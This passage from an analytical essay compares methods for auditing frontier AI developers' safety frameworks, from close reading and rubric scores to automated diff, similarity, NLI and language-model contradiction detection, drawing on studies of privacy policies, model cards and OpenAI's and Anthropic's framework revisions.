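The lower bar for severe harm may explain part of the difference, but influence operations would seldom meet even its threshold of fifty deaths in one incident. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI wrote the newer document partly to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice, which has the same four categories. The two policies therefore differ in purpose and don't contradict each other on this point.

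However, the legal category created a problem inside the Frontier Governance Framework. To decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". The framework describes three tiers each for cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Under harmful manipulation, it refers to "this risk tier" but never describes one, so OpenAI can't carry out that part of the review as written. The CBRN tiers have a smaller gap, since the upper two describe only biological and chemical threats.

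The difference at the highest cyber threshold matters more. The top tier in the Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development. In the newer document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable and implies that continued development also needs approval. These commitments are compatible with the older policy but weaker, and OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53.

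The newer document, which OpenAI published three months after The Midas Project made its allegation, also omits the clause at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Anyone making the same allegation today would have to explain why SB 53 covers a requirement that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. They could cite OpenAI's statement that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", but that statement may not make every clause of the older policy enforceable.

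### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic separated its voluntary and legal commitments earlier. It had endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes instead of submitting its RSP. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In her account, Anthropic is legally bound only by its vague promises and not by its detailed ones.

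These policies don't contradict each other either, since Anthropic can follow both and nothing in Gallagher's account suggests that they make incompatible claims. Her criticism is that Anthropic treated the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments". The thinner document fits that motive, but it also fits ordinary legal caution, since a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to make fewer promises.

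One difference between the two documents has also disappeared since Anthropic wrote the compliance framework. The RSP then still included the commitment to pause, its best-known promise, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, two months after the law took effect. The voluntary policy is still the more detailed of the two.

Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, because the document is easy to satisfy. A finding of compliance therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how much the document requires. GPT-5.3-Codex raised the opposite problem. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had broken its framework, but was uneasy that SB 53 would punish the company for making good commitments and admitting it hadn't met them. If regulators enforce only the promises that companies choose to put in their legal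 documents, companies are safest moving their most specific promises out of those documents.

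## Computational comparison and automatic detection of contradictions

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a table, a numbered section and an appendix in the same PDF, and critics had to read all three to make their case. Software could in principle compare every sentence of a framework with every other sentence, with earlier versions of the framework and with system cards. Researchers have mostly tested such tools on privacy policies and company filings, which are far more numerous than safety frameworks.

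### Extracting the text and marking differences

A program first has to turn a PDF or web page into plain text, and mistakes at this step affect everything after it. Tables are especially risky because software may drop them or run their cells together. OpenAI put the risk thresholds of its 2023 framework in tables, so a careless extraction could keep the framework's commitments but lose the thresholds that trigger them.

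For *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020) collected 1,071,488 privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites, using Internet Archive copies that span over two decades. Their program opened each archived homepage and downloaded any linked page whose link text suggested a privacy policy. A classifier then removed pages that were not privacy policies. Of the pages it kept, 98% were privacy policies (precision), and it kept 93% of the real policies (recall).

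The program saved each site's homepage, and the policies it linked to, at most once every six months. That was enough to show that policies had doubled in length over twenty years, and that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had prompted the most widespread changes of the last decade. Safety frameworks would need more frequent snapshots, since xAI once replaced a framework file after two days.

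The simplest way to compare two clean texts is a diff, which finds the longest sequence of lines that appear in both versions in the same order and marks all other lines as added or deleted. Amos and colleagues put their collection on the code-sharing site GitHub, which displays diffs, so that readers can follow how each policy changed.

A diff shows every change in the extracted text, but it gives a corrected comma the same prominence as a deleted commitment. If a developer changes the margins of a PDF, the lines break in different places and a line-by-line diff may mark the whole page as changed. Comparing word by word avoids this, but a paragraph that has only moved still shows up as one deletion and one addition.

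### Similarity scores

Suppose a framework says "We will pause training until safeguards are in place", and the next version changes "will" to "may". A word-by-word diff would mark the changed word. But if the developer had also reorganised the document, the program would first have to match each new sentence to the corresponding old one. This step, called sentence alignment, usually depends on a similarity score.

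A common score is the cosine similarity of word counts. For sentences in which no word repeats, it is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{number of shared words}}{\sqrt{\text{words in first} \times \text{words in second}}}$$

The "will" and "may" sentences share eight of their nine words, so their similarity is 8/√(9 × 9), or 0.89. If the new version instead read "Training stops unless protections exist", it would keep much of the original meaning but share only one word with the original, "training". Its similarity would be 1/√(9 × 5), or 0.15. A program that required a score of at least 0.5 for a match would report that the developer had removed the old promise and added an unrelated one.

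The usual refinement, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that appear in many documents. That helps a search engine but makes this problem worse, because "will" and "may" are common in almost any policy. If they counted half as much as the other eight words, the similarity of the first pair would rise to 0.97. Counting character edits doesn't help either, since turning "will" into "may" takes only four in a sentence of 52 characters.

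Similarity scores are better for choosing which documents to read. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, measured how much US companies changed the wording and structure from one regular financial report to the next. They calculated that an investor who bought shares in companies that had changed little and bet against those that had changed a lot would have beaten the expected return by up to 1.88 percentage points a month. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* gives a lower range of 0.34 to 0.58 points when larger companies count for more.

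Share prices did not react when the reports came out. They moved only later, when news or earnings revealed the underlying problem. Investors had money at stake and the evidence was in two public documents, but Cohen and colleagues concluded that they were not paying attention to the changes. Publishing a revised safety framework therefore does not guarantee that anyone will notice what changed.

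The statistical method itself is unlikely to transfer to AI safety frameworks. Seven developers have made nineteen labelled revisions in total, which is too few to establish a pattern, and there is no measure comparable to a share price for testing whether larger revisions were worse.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) applied all three measures (character edits, word counts and TF-IDF) to models on Hugging Face. The dataset covered 1.86 million models, about two-thirds of which had a model card. Models adapted from the same original had more similar documentation than random pairs did. But the cards also became shorter and relied more on templates over successive rounds of adaptation. Two cards written from the same template can score as nearly identical even if they differ on the fact an auditor is checking.

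### Embeddings and inference models

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a sentence. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a sentence about "safeguards" can match one about "protections". A good embedding model should identify "Training stops unless protections exist" as a likely successor to the original promise. It will probably also place the "will" and "may" sentences close together, because they are about the same thing. Embeddings help align corresponding sentences, but someone still has to check whether the obligation changed.

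Embeddings also reflect a developer's house style. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) computed embeddings of the model cards for the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. The cards of several developers formed distinct clusters, while those of many others were scattered. The frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta could therefore have very different embeddings just because different people wrote them. Comparing two versions of one developer's framework avoids most of this problem.

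Natural language inference (NLI) models are closer to what an auditor needs. Given two sentences, the model classifies the first as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. A search for contradictions would still miss a change from "will" to "may", because saying that a company may pause doesn't contradict saying that it will.

Running the model in both directions, from the old wording to the new and from the new to the old, should work better. "We will pause" implies that the company may pause, but "we may pause" doesn't imply that it will. If the old wording implies the new but not the reverse, the developer has probably weakened the promise. If only the new wording implies the old, that would suggest the developer strengthened it.

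That test depends on the model handling small words correctly, which is doubtful. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that these models exceed 90% accuracy on general benchmarks but do much worse on legal text, with one scoring 66% on questions about statutes. They also tend to rely on how many words two sentences share, a shortcut that would fail badly on a pair with eight of nine words in common.

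### PolicyLint and its false alarms

Programs can also use explicit rules to look for contradictions. The best-known example is *PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019), a tool built to check the privacy policies of Android apps. One recipe app's policy, for instance, denied collecting personally identifiable information but later mentioned collecting email addresses.

PolicyLint reduces each relevant sentence to four parts: who acts, whether they collect or share data, which data, and who receives it. It also builds a hierarchy of terms from phrases such as "demographic information, such as your age and gender", so it can treat age as a kind of demographic information. It then searches for pairs of statements in which one affirms a practice and the other denies it.

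PolicyLint classifies each conflict by the positions of its terms in the hierarchy. Claiming to collect email addresses but no personal information is a "logical contradiction". Claiming to collect personal information but not email addresses is only a "narrowing definition", because the company may be collecting other kinds of personal information.

Andow and colleagues ran the tool on 11,430 policies and found logical contradictions in 14.2% of them. They checked 510 contradictions by hand and rejected 14, for a precision of 97.3%. They also emailed the companies responsible. Of the 244 that received the email, 11 replied, and three of those corrected their policies. One company disagreed, arguing that an email address is personal information only if it contains something identifying, such as a name.

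In contrast, *PoliGraph*, a 2022 paper about a rival tool, reports that 79 of the 86 contradictions PolicyLint found in a test set were false alarms when checked manually. (The paper later gives the total as 83, with seven real contradictions.) Some false alarms came from policies that said the company collected data to provide a service but not for advertising. Others came from policies that treated children differently from adults, or distinguished sharing data from selling it.

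The two checks differ partly because Andow and colleagues chose which categories to examine and started with the most popular apps. They also used a broader idea of contradiction, counting policies that deny collecting a user's location but mention collecting IP addresses, from which a company can estimate location. Some of these policies are misleading without being contradictory. Andow and colleagues warned that a person has to verify each result, as with software that flags possible bugs in code. The 14.2% is therefore better understood as the share of policies with something worth checking.

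*PoliGraph* added purposes, types of user and more specific actions to its tool. Of 1,566 pairs of statements derived from PolicyLint's results, the new tool kept 211, and the researchers judged 53 of those, about a quarter, to be real contradictions. More than half of the 211 were false alarms caused by details the tool couldn't represent, such as a policy's distinction between visiting a site and signing up.

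This is a bad sign for safety frameworks, which consist largely of conditions. A program that ignored the conditions in OpenAI's clause on competitors' releases would report that the clause contradicts the promise of safeguards at the High threshold.

Rule-based tools also miss many statements. For twelve common data types, PolicyLint found 30% of the collection statements that human readers found, and the newer tool found 71%. *Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a ChatGPT-based system clearly outperformed PolicyLint overall, because PolicyLint was precise but missed too many statements.

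### Language models as readers

Brackin's study, published in August 2026, combines most of these tools to examine the privacy policies of 123 companies. It looks for cases where a policy makes a promise but describes a practice elsewhere that undermines it. Three language models first rewrite each policy as short statements and label each one as a promise or a practice. The program then pairs promises with practices and discards pairs that are unlikely to conflict, in stages.

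| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| All promises paired with all practices in the same policy | 95,585 |
| After filtering by topic | 53,797 |
| After removing incompatible actors, activities and conditions | 15,112 |
| After filtering by embedding similarity | 3,965 |
| Flagged as contradictory by an NLI model | 704 |
| Judged by three language models | 293 |
| Contradictory according to at least two of the three | 32 |

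The 32 contradictions come from 15 companies, or 12.2% of the total. Walmart, for example, promises not to share customers' text-message consent with third parties for marketing, but elsewhere says it discloses "all categories of personal information" to certain third parties. The run took about two hours and cost about $8.

The results allow a rough test of the NLI model. Across this collection and an older one of 115 policies from 2015, all three language models rejected 562 pairs that the NLI model had scored above 0.95 for contradiction. One pair, scored at 0.9997, came from the gaming company Roblox, which promised not to share video data and elsewhere described sharing usernames and email addresses with event hosts. The two statements concern different data.

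The NLI model also seems to miss contradictions. In an earlier pilot, which compared longer passages, the language models confirmed 126 contradictions, and the NLI model had scored 112 of them (89%) too low to flag.

These figures measure disagreement between programs, and it isn't obvious which program was right. In the same pilot, a human reviewer judged 45 of the 71 pairs flagged by the NLI model to be genuine contradictions. The language models dismissed 57 of the 71, which must include at least 31 of the 45. They sometimes interpreted a promise too literally, or accepted a practice because of a distinction that the promise didn't contain. Brackin states that nobody has compared the final results with the judgement of privacy lawyers, so their precision is unknown.

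The choice of judges also affects the result. Google's model classified 6.5% of the pairs as contradictory, Anthropic's 13.0% and OpenAI's 16.4%. If Brackin had required all three to agree, the result would have been 12 contradictions at eight companies.

Embedding similarity was a poor way to choose which pairs to check for contradictions. Brackin repeated the study seven months later with different models and found that, with the similarity threshold, 13.0% of the companies had a contradiction, close to the original figure. Removing the threshold raised the share to 20.3%, because pairs with low similarity were contradictory about as often as the rest.

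In a later audit of the saved files, Brackin also discovered that a software error had kept the models from receiving any of the human annotations for the 2015 policies, because the labels were mismatched. The run had finished normally with plausible output, and the error had gone unnoticed until then. This is a good argument for publishing the intermediate results of any automated audit.

A developer can pass this kind of test by promising very little. Brackin instructed the judges not to count a practice as a contradiction if the promise's hedged wording permits it. The program found only three promises in Airbnb's policy and no contradictions. Likewise, if an AI developer changed every "will" in its framework to "may", a detector would find fewer contradictions.

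Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, both among the 123 companies, had a confirmed contradiction in its privacy policy, but Brackin warns against treating that as a sign of better practices. Models from both companies were among the judges.

### Following the links between AI documents

An automated audit can also go wrong by reading too few documents. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) studied what the developers of 26 code-writing models disclose about 20 ethical topics, including pay, privacy and carbon emissions. They scored the model cards alone, then added the papers, dataset descriptions and other documents the cards link to.

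A language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each topic in each document. The first is whether the document mentions the topic, and the last is whether it provides something verifiable, such as a figure or a link. The score is the number of "yes" answers before the first "no". The average score was 1.77 out of 5 for the cards alone and 2.82 with the linked documents.

The linked documents had an even greater effect on comparisons between releases. Xu and colleagues found 40 cases in which a score changed by three points or more from one release to the next, either in the cards alone or with the linked documents included. The cards alone missed 19 of these changes. They showed the other 21, but by the paper's totals, 17 of those were no longer large once the linked documents were included. The cards alone show disclosure worsening in 14 cases and improving in 7, while the cards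 and linked documents together show it worsening in 7 and improving in 16.

An auditor who compares only model cards can miss a change in what a developer reports. None of the model cards for the OLMo family contains evidence on emissions, so comparing them shows no change. But the technical papers for the first two generations give emissions figures, and the paper for the third doesn't. An auditor who compared only the system cards of two OpenAI models could also be misled if OpenAI had moved a result into a separate report.

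Following links can also introduce errors. Two of the 19 missed changes exist only because a model's page links to a paper about a different model. Two of the code repositories in the study had new names by the time Xu and colleagues visited them, and now describe a later generation of models. The same could easily happen with safety frameworks, since an old system card may link to a page where the developer has since posted a new version of the framework.

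Xu and colleagues also found, by hand, an apparent contradiction between the model card and the paper for Meta's Code Llama. The card gives training emissions of 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the paper gives 228.55 tonnes. The card covers nine models, and the paper, which Meta updated later, covers twelve. Their scoring method could not have revealed the discrepancy because it gives each model the highest score among its documents, whether or not the documents agree.

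The language model was fairly accurate, giving exactly the same score as a human in 76% of cases after weighting the sample to match the full set. On the 80 cases that two people scored independently, the model matched their scores 69% of the time, while they matched each other 79% of the time. The model had to quote a passage for every "yes", and the program checked that all 2,589 quotations appeared in the documents. An audit of safety frameworks could easily copy this check, although a genuine quotation may fail to support the answer.

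The study also gives some support for using similarity scores. Disclosure changed more between releases when the developer had rewritten more of the card, even after controlling for how many releases apart the models were. The partial correlation between similarity and change was −0.45, so similarity explains about a fifth of the remaining variation, which is enough to help an auditor decide where to look first.

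Matching sections by their headings would be less reliable because headings vary so much. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in about a hundred sets of model documentation, including 97 for information about how to use a model. The paper's system retrieved relevant passages through a search service and had three language models vote on how complete the documentation was. Evaluating the documentation of 50 models this way cost less than $3. The paper tested the system on many types of model, which shows that it can handle different formats but not that its grades are correct.

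### Applying the tools to safety frameworks

None of these studies automatically checks safety frameworks for contradictions, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such an audit. Zhu used language models to trace promises from one version to the next, and Vasileiou and Derendiaeva's system compared passages of disaster policy.

Checking every pair of commitments within a framework for contradictions is probably affordable. Zhu traced 536 older commitments through twelve revisions, or about 45 per framework, which makes roughly 1,000 pairs in each. A language model could read them all, so an auditor could skip the similarity and NLI filters that Brackin needed to reduce 95,585 pairs to a manageable number. Those filters probably discarded many real contradictions.

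But a model given only two sentences would lack the definitions and exceptions that might reconcile them. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, the meaning of one requirement in OpenAI's table depended on a list in an appendix. It would be better to give the model the whole framework with each pair and have it quote any passage that removes the conflict. The auditor could then check that passage instead of relying on the model's verdict.

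A framework can also be inconsistent because it leaves something out. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to a risk tier for harmful manipulation that it never describes. A search for pairs of contradictory sentences would miss this, so the program would need a separate check that the framework defines every term and tier it mentions.

To measure the error rate, researchers could insert contradictions into copies of real frameworks and count how many the program finds. This would be quick but would cover only the kinds of contradiction the researchers thought of. In a more demanding test, lawyers would read all 1,000 or so pairs from one framework, including those the program rejected, without seeing the program's answers.

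## Where the methods agree, where they clash and what text cannot show

Researchers and critics have applied nearly all of these methods to one document, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the table below, the rubric score comes from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the close reading from Coggins and Saeri, and the share of announced changes from Zhu.

| Method | Question | Verdict on version 2 | Blind spot |
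|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse and frame analysis | Which harms does OpenAI emphasise or leave out? | Severe harms in, most everyday harms out | OpenAI's other policies |
| Close reading | How firmly has OpenAI bound itself? | Requests some evaluations, demands none | Tests that OpenAI runs without having promised them |
| Checklist scoring | How much of a good framework has OpenAI written down? | 33%, second of twelve | Contradictions, and thresholds set too high |
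| Case reports | Has OpenAI quietly dropped a promise? | Yes, on fine-tuned models | Changes that nobody noticed |
| Tracing every commitment | What share of its changes did OpenAI clearly announce? | 43% | How much each change matters |
| Cross-document checks | Did OpenAI report doing what it promised? | Not for one model's misalignment safeguards | Work that OpenAI did not publish |
| Automatic comparison | Do any two passages conflict? | No known result | Conditions elsewhere in the document |

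### Shared findings and different verdicts

Three of the methods lead to the same weakness, OpenAI's heavily conditional promise to work with outside testers. Close reading reveals the conditions. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25% for outside replication of its evaluations because OpenAI can choose whether to involve outsiders. Zhu found the clause while looking for what had replaced the 2023 promise of access for researchers and governments.

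The case reports and Zhu's count also overlap on fine-tuning. Adler complained that OpenAI had narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models without listing the change. Zhu chose another passage on fine-tuning, in footnote 6 of version 2, as a prime example of a silent weakening. It states that if a model is below the High threshold, models OpenAI derives from it, for instance by fine-tuning, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The changelog doesn't mention this either.

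This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies are not fully independent. Six of the eleven examples that Zhu used to calibrate the coding are changes to xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks that Stelling and colleagues had already listed, so the two studies were bound to agree on those. The OpenAI examples are Zhu's own, but Adler's criticism had already been public for more than a year.

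Elsewhere, the methods lead to different verdicts on the same words because they are designed to answer different questions. OpenAI lost marks on the rubric for its clause on rivals' releases. Zhu codes the clause as a weakening that OpenAI announced, and AI Lab Watch welcomed it. All three verdicts can be right, since a company can weaken a promise, announce the change and have good reasons for it.

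Version 2 of OpenAI's framework came second on the rubric, which is harder to reconcile with Coggins and Saeri's conclusion that it guarantees no mitigation at all. Part of the explanation is that it scored only 33%. The rubric also rewards detail, and OpenAI describes its procedures in detail, whereas Coggins and Saeri asked whether anyone could skip them.

The two studies also apply different standards to frameworks. Stelling and colleagues distinguish frameworks that help a company learn to manage new risks from those that let outsiders hold it to account, and they find that current ones fit the first purpose better. A company that is still learning has good reason to write "may", but a regulator who has to enforce the framework can reasonably object to that wording.

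### Anthropic's high score and weaker successor

Anthropic has the highest rubric score, 34%, for version 2.2 of its policy. Of the changes that Zhu traced from that version to version 3.0, 93% weaken a commitment. Both findings can be correct, but the 34% does not describe Anthropic's current policy.

The 93% also covers only the existing commitments that Anthropic changed (56 of 60) and leaves out the 26 it added. Some of the additions, such as regular Risk Reports, might earn marks of their own.

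In a few places, wording that earned high marks disappeared in the next revision. Anthropic was the only developer with full marks for how often it evaluates its models, because version 2.2 set both a time interval and a fourfold rise in effective computing power as triggers, but version 3.0 no longer has the computing trigger. Naver scored 90% on the same criterion for tests every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance, but Zhu found no equivalent figures in Naver's next version. Microsoft scored 90% for describing its governance, partly because of its six-monthly reviews, which may now be a year apart.

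### The penalty on detailed frameworks

A developer scores higher for making precise promises but draws criticism if it later withdraws them. A developer that never gives a number scores lower but avoids that criticism.

For six frameworks, Zhu traced the same version that Stelling and colleagues had scored. "Weakened" again includes commitments that the developer removed or relocated in its next revision.

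| Version | Rubric score | Commitments | Weakened in next revision | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 | 34% | 69 | 56 | 81% |
| Meta 1.1 | 21% | 49 | 11 | 22% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 20% | 39 | 6 | 15% |
| Microsoft 1 | 18% | 40 | 9 | 23% |
| xAI, Aug 2025 | 16% | 43 | 1 | 2% |
| Naver, 2024 | 10% | 17 | 11 | 65% |

Frameworks with higher scores tend to contain more commitments, so simply counting the weakened ones is unfair to their developers. Anthropic weakened five times as many commitments as Naver, but it had four times as many to begin with. Comparing shares instead corrects for this, and Anthropic still comes out worst. Having more commitments therefore helps explain why Anthropic weakened 56, but not why it weakened four-fifths of them at once. xAI's 2% is misleadingly low, since it weakened half of its commitments in the next revision.

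Part of the penalty remains even in percentages, because a commitment already at the top of the obligation ladder can't move up. A firmly worded framework therefore has more room to weaken than to strengthen.

Searches for contradictions penalise detailed frameworks even more, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of commitments. Naver's 17 commitments make 136 pairs, while Anthropic's 69 make 2,346. An auditor who reports the number of contradictions in a framework should also report the number of possible pairs.

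Candour carries a similar penalty. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, critics relied on OpenAI's own admission that its monitoring was inadequate.

The silent revision rate has the same problem, since xAI explained none of its changes and so has no rate. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework does have a changelog, which describes four versions, but Zhu could find only the latest because Anthropic had withdrawn the other three from the portal that hosts the framework. Readers therefore can't check the changes Anthropic describes. An auditor should list missing changelogs and missing texts beside any rate, so that they count against the developer.

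### What published text leaves open

Comparing two texts cannot establish whether a developer's practice changed along with its wording. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric may underrate a company that has careful procedures but hasn't described them, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and ignores them.

Developers sometimes do more than their frameworks require, and sometimes less. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it reported tests for hallucination, fairness and bias, which Coggins and Saeri read the Preparedness Framework as allowing but not requiring. xAI did less than its framework requires when it released Grok 4 without a model card.

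Ratings that also count research and model cards can differ greatly from the scores on this rubric. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

A sequence of documents can suggest why a developer changed its framework without proving it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, according to Stelling and colleagues. In August, xAI published a final framework without those thresholds. The documents don't show whether xAI dropped them because Grok 4 had passed them or because the company had decided they were a poor measure of danger.

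Motive is just as hard to establish when a developer leaves a change out of its account of a new version. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security, and expected these to include tests by well-known experts. Zhu found a looser counterpart in the Frontier Compliance Framework, where Anthropic states that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic doesn't connect the two in its account of version 3.0. Someone may have wanted to obscure the change, or the drafters may have thought they were only moving the commitment to another document. An auditor would need drafts, comments and emails to find out.

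Even the basic chronology is uncertain. Because the earlier texts were gone, Zhu had to use the compliance framework of July 2026, five months after version 3.0 took effect. Public documents no longer show what that framework contained in February.

Outsiders also can't read many of the rules and records that a framework depends on. OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards go to its advisers, and Google DeepMind no longer names the bodies that review its decisions. In Zhu's data, developers did not clearly announce 78% of changes to governance commitments, compared with 46% of changes to what they evaluate.

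Formal rules may be a poor guide to who has power. OpenAI's board has the formal power to reverse the chief executive's decisions, yet Coggins and Saeri point out that its public attempt to hold him accountable in 2023 failed. The board was largely different then, but a reader could not have predicted the outcome from its formal powers.

People who helped write these documents sometimes describe the process. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to conclude that models fell short of a threshold is useful, though he was defending a revision he had led.

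### Drafting to pass the audit

If regulators or rating groups adopt one of these methods, developers can start writing with it in mind.

A developer could get a silent revision rate of zero by rewording every paragraph and publishing a redline, but readers would then have to find a few important deletions among hundreds of harmless edits.

A developer can lower its rate more subtly by adding trivial commitments and listing them in its changelog, because new commitments count as changes. OpenAI failed to clearly announce 24 of its 42 changes, a strict rate of 57%. If it had also added 40 trivial commitments and listed them all, the rate would have fallen to 24 of 82, or 29%, although OpenAI would have been no more open about the commitments it had weakened. Auditors can guard against this by also calculating the rate without additions, which for OpenAI is 20 of 32, or 63%.

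Vague wording makes contradictions harder to find but lowers a developer's score on the rubric, where "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Using several methods together therefore makes an audit harder to game.

A skilful drafter could still satisfy most of these methods with a framework that permits almost any release. For example, a developer could promise to test every model and to cancel the release of any that could kill ten million people. The promise is firm, its numerical threshold would earn marks, and the developer would probably never need to weaken or break it.

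Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A company can score well for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch dangerous models in time. It can also score well for promising an outside audit even if it then chooses an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. Someone who understands the risks still has to judge whether the promises are adequate, because counting or comparing them cannot show this.

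### What inside access would add

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, including governance records, training details, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff.

They want auditors to learn who is responsible for what, how the company produces its documents and what incentives the writers face. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for instance, an auditor could ask when OpenAI's staff first adopted the narrow reading of the misalignment clause, and whether anyone objected. The answers could help establish whether the staff really discovered an ambiguity in the clause or claimed one because it was convenient.

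Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest. An auditor may reach an accurate, favourable finding about a company's main public model and still miss a riskier internal model or a version built for one customer. This can easily happen when an auditor relies on system cards, because a card usually covers a single release. Findings can also go out of date within days or weeks, for example if the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold.

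The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second is a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, auditors rely partly on what the company tells them, so they can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The top two levels, at which auditors would take much less on trust, are not yet feasible. So for now, auditors with access would probably be better at finding out whether a practice had changed than whether someone had meant to hide the change.

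Some of the proposal's many co-authors work for organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations might gain from more auditing. To address conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

The published text would still matter if auditors had inside access. Part of their job would be to compare a company's practices with its own policies, and they couldn't verify that OpenAI had "sufficiently minimized" a risk without knowing what that phrase means. Outsiders would often see only a summary or redacted version of the audit report, so they would still be judging the company from a document.

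According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal teams by 31 December to check the safety of their models. The six are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September agreement behind this deadline as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

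Close reading also shows that the promise to hire an auditor, though definite and dated, could be kept by signing a contract on the last day of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January, and it would review compliance with the accord, which is a different document from a safety framework. None of the five dated commitments that Stan lists requires the auditor to check a framework or publish any findings.

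Much will depend on what the companies ask their auditors to examine. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised outside reviews roughly once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The promise earned it 75% on the rubric. Under the same limit, an auditor of OpenAI could confirm that the chief executive had the authority to accept a risk, but would not have to assess how large the risk was.
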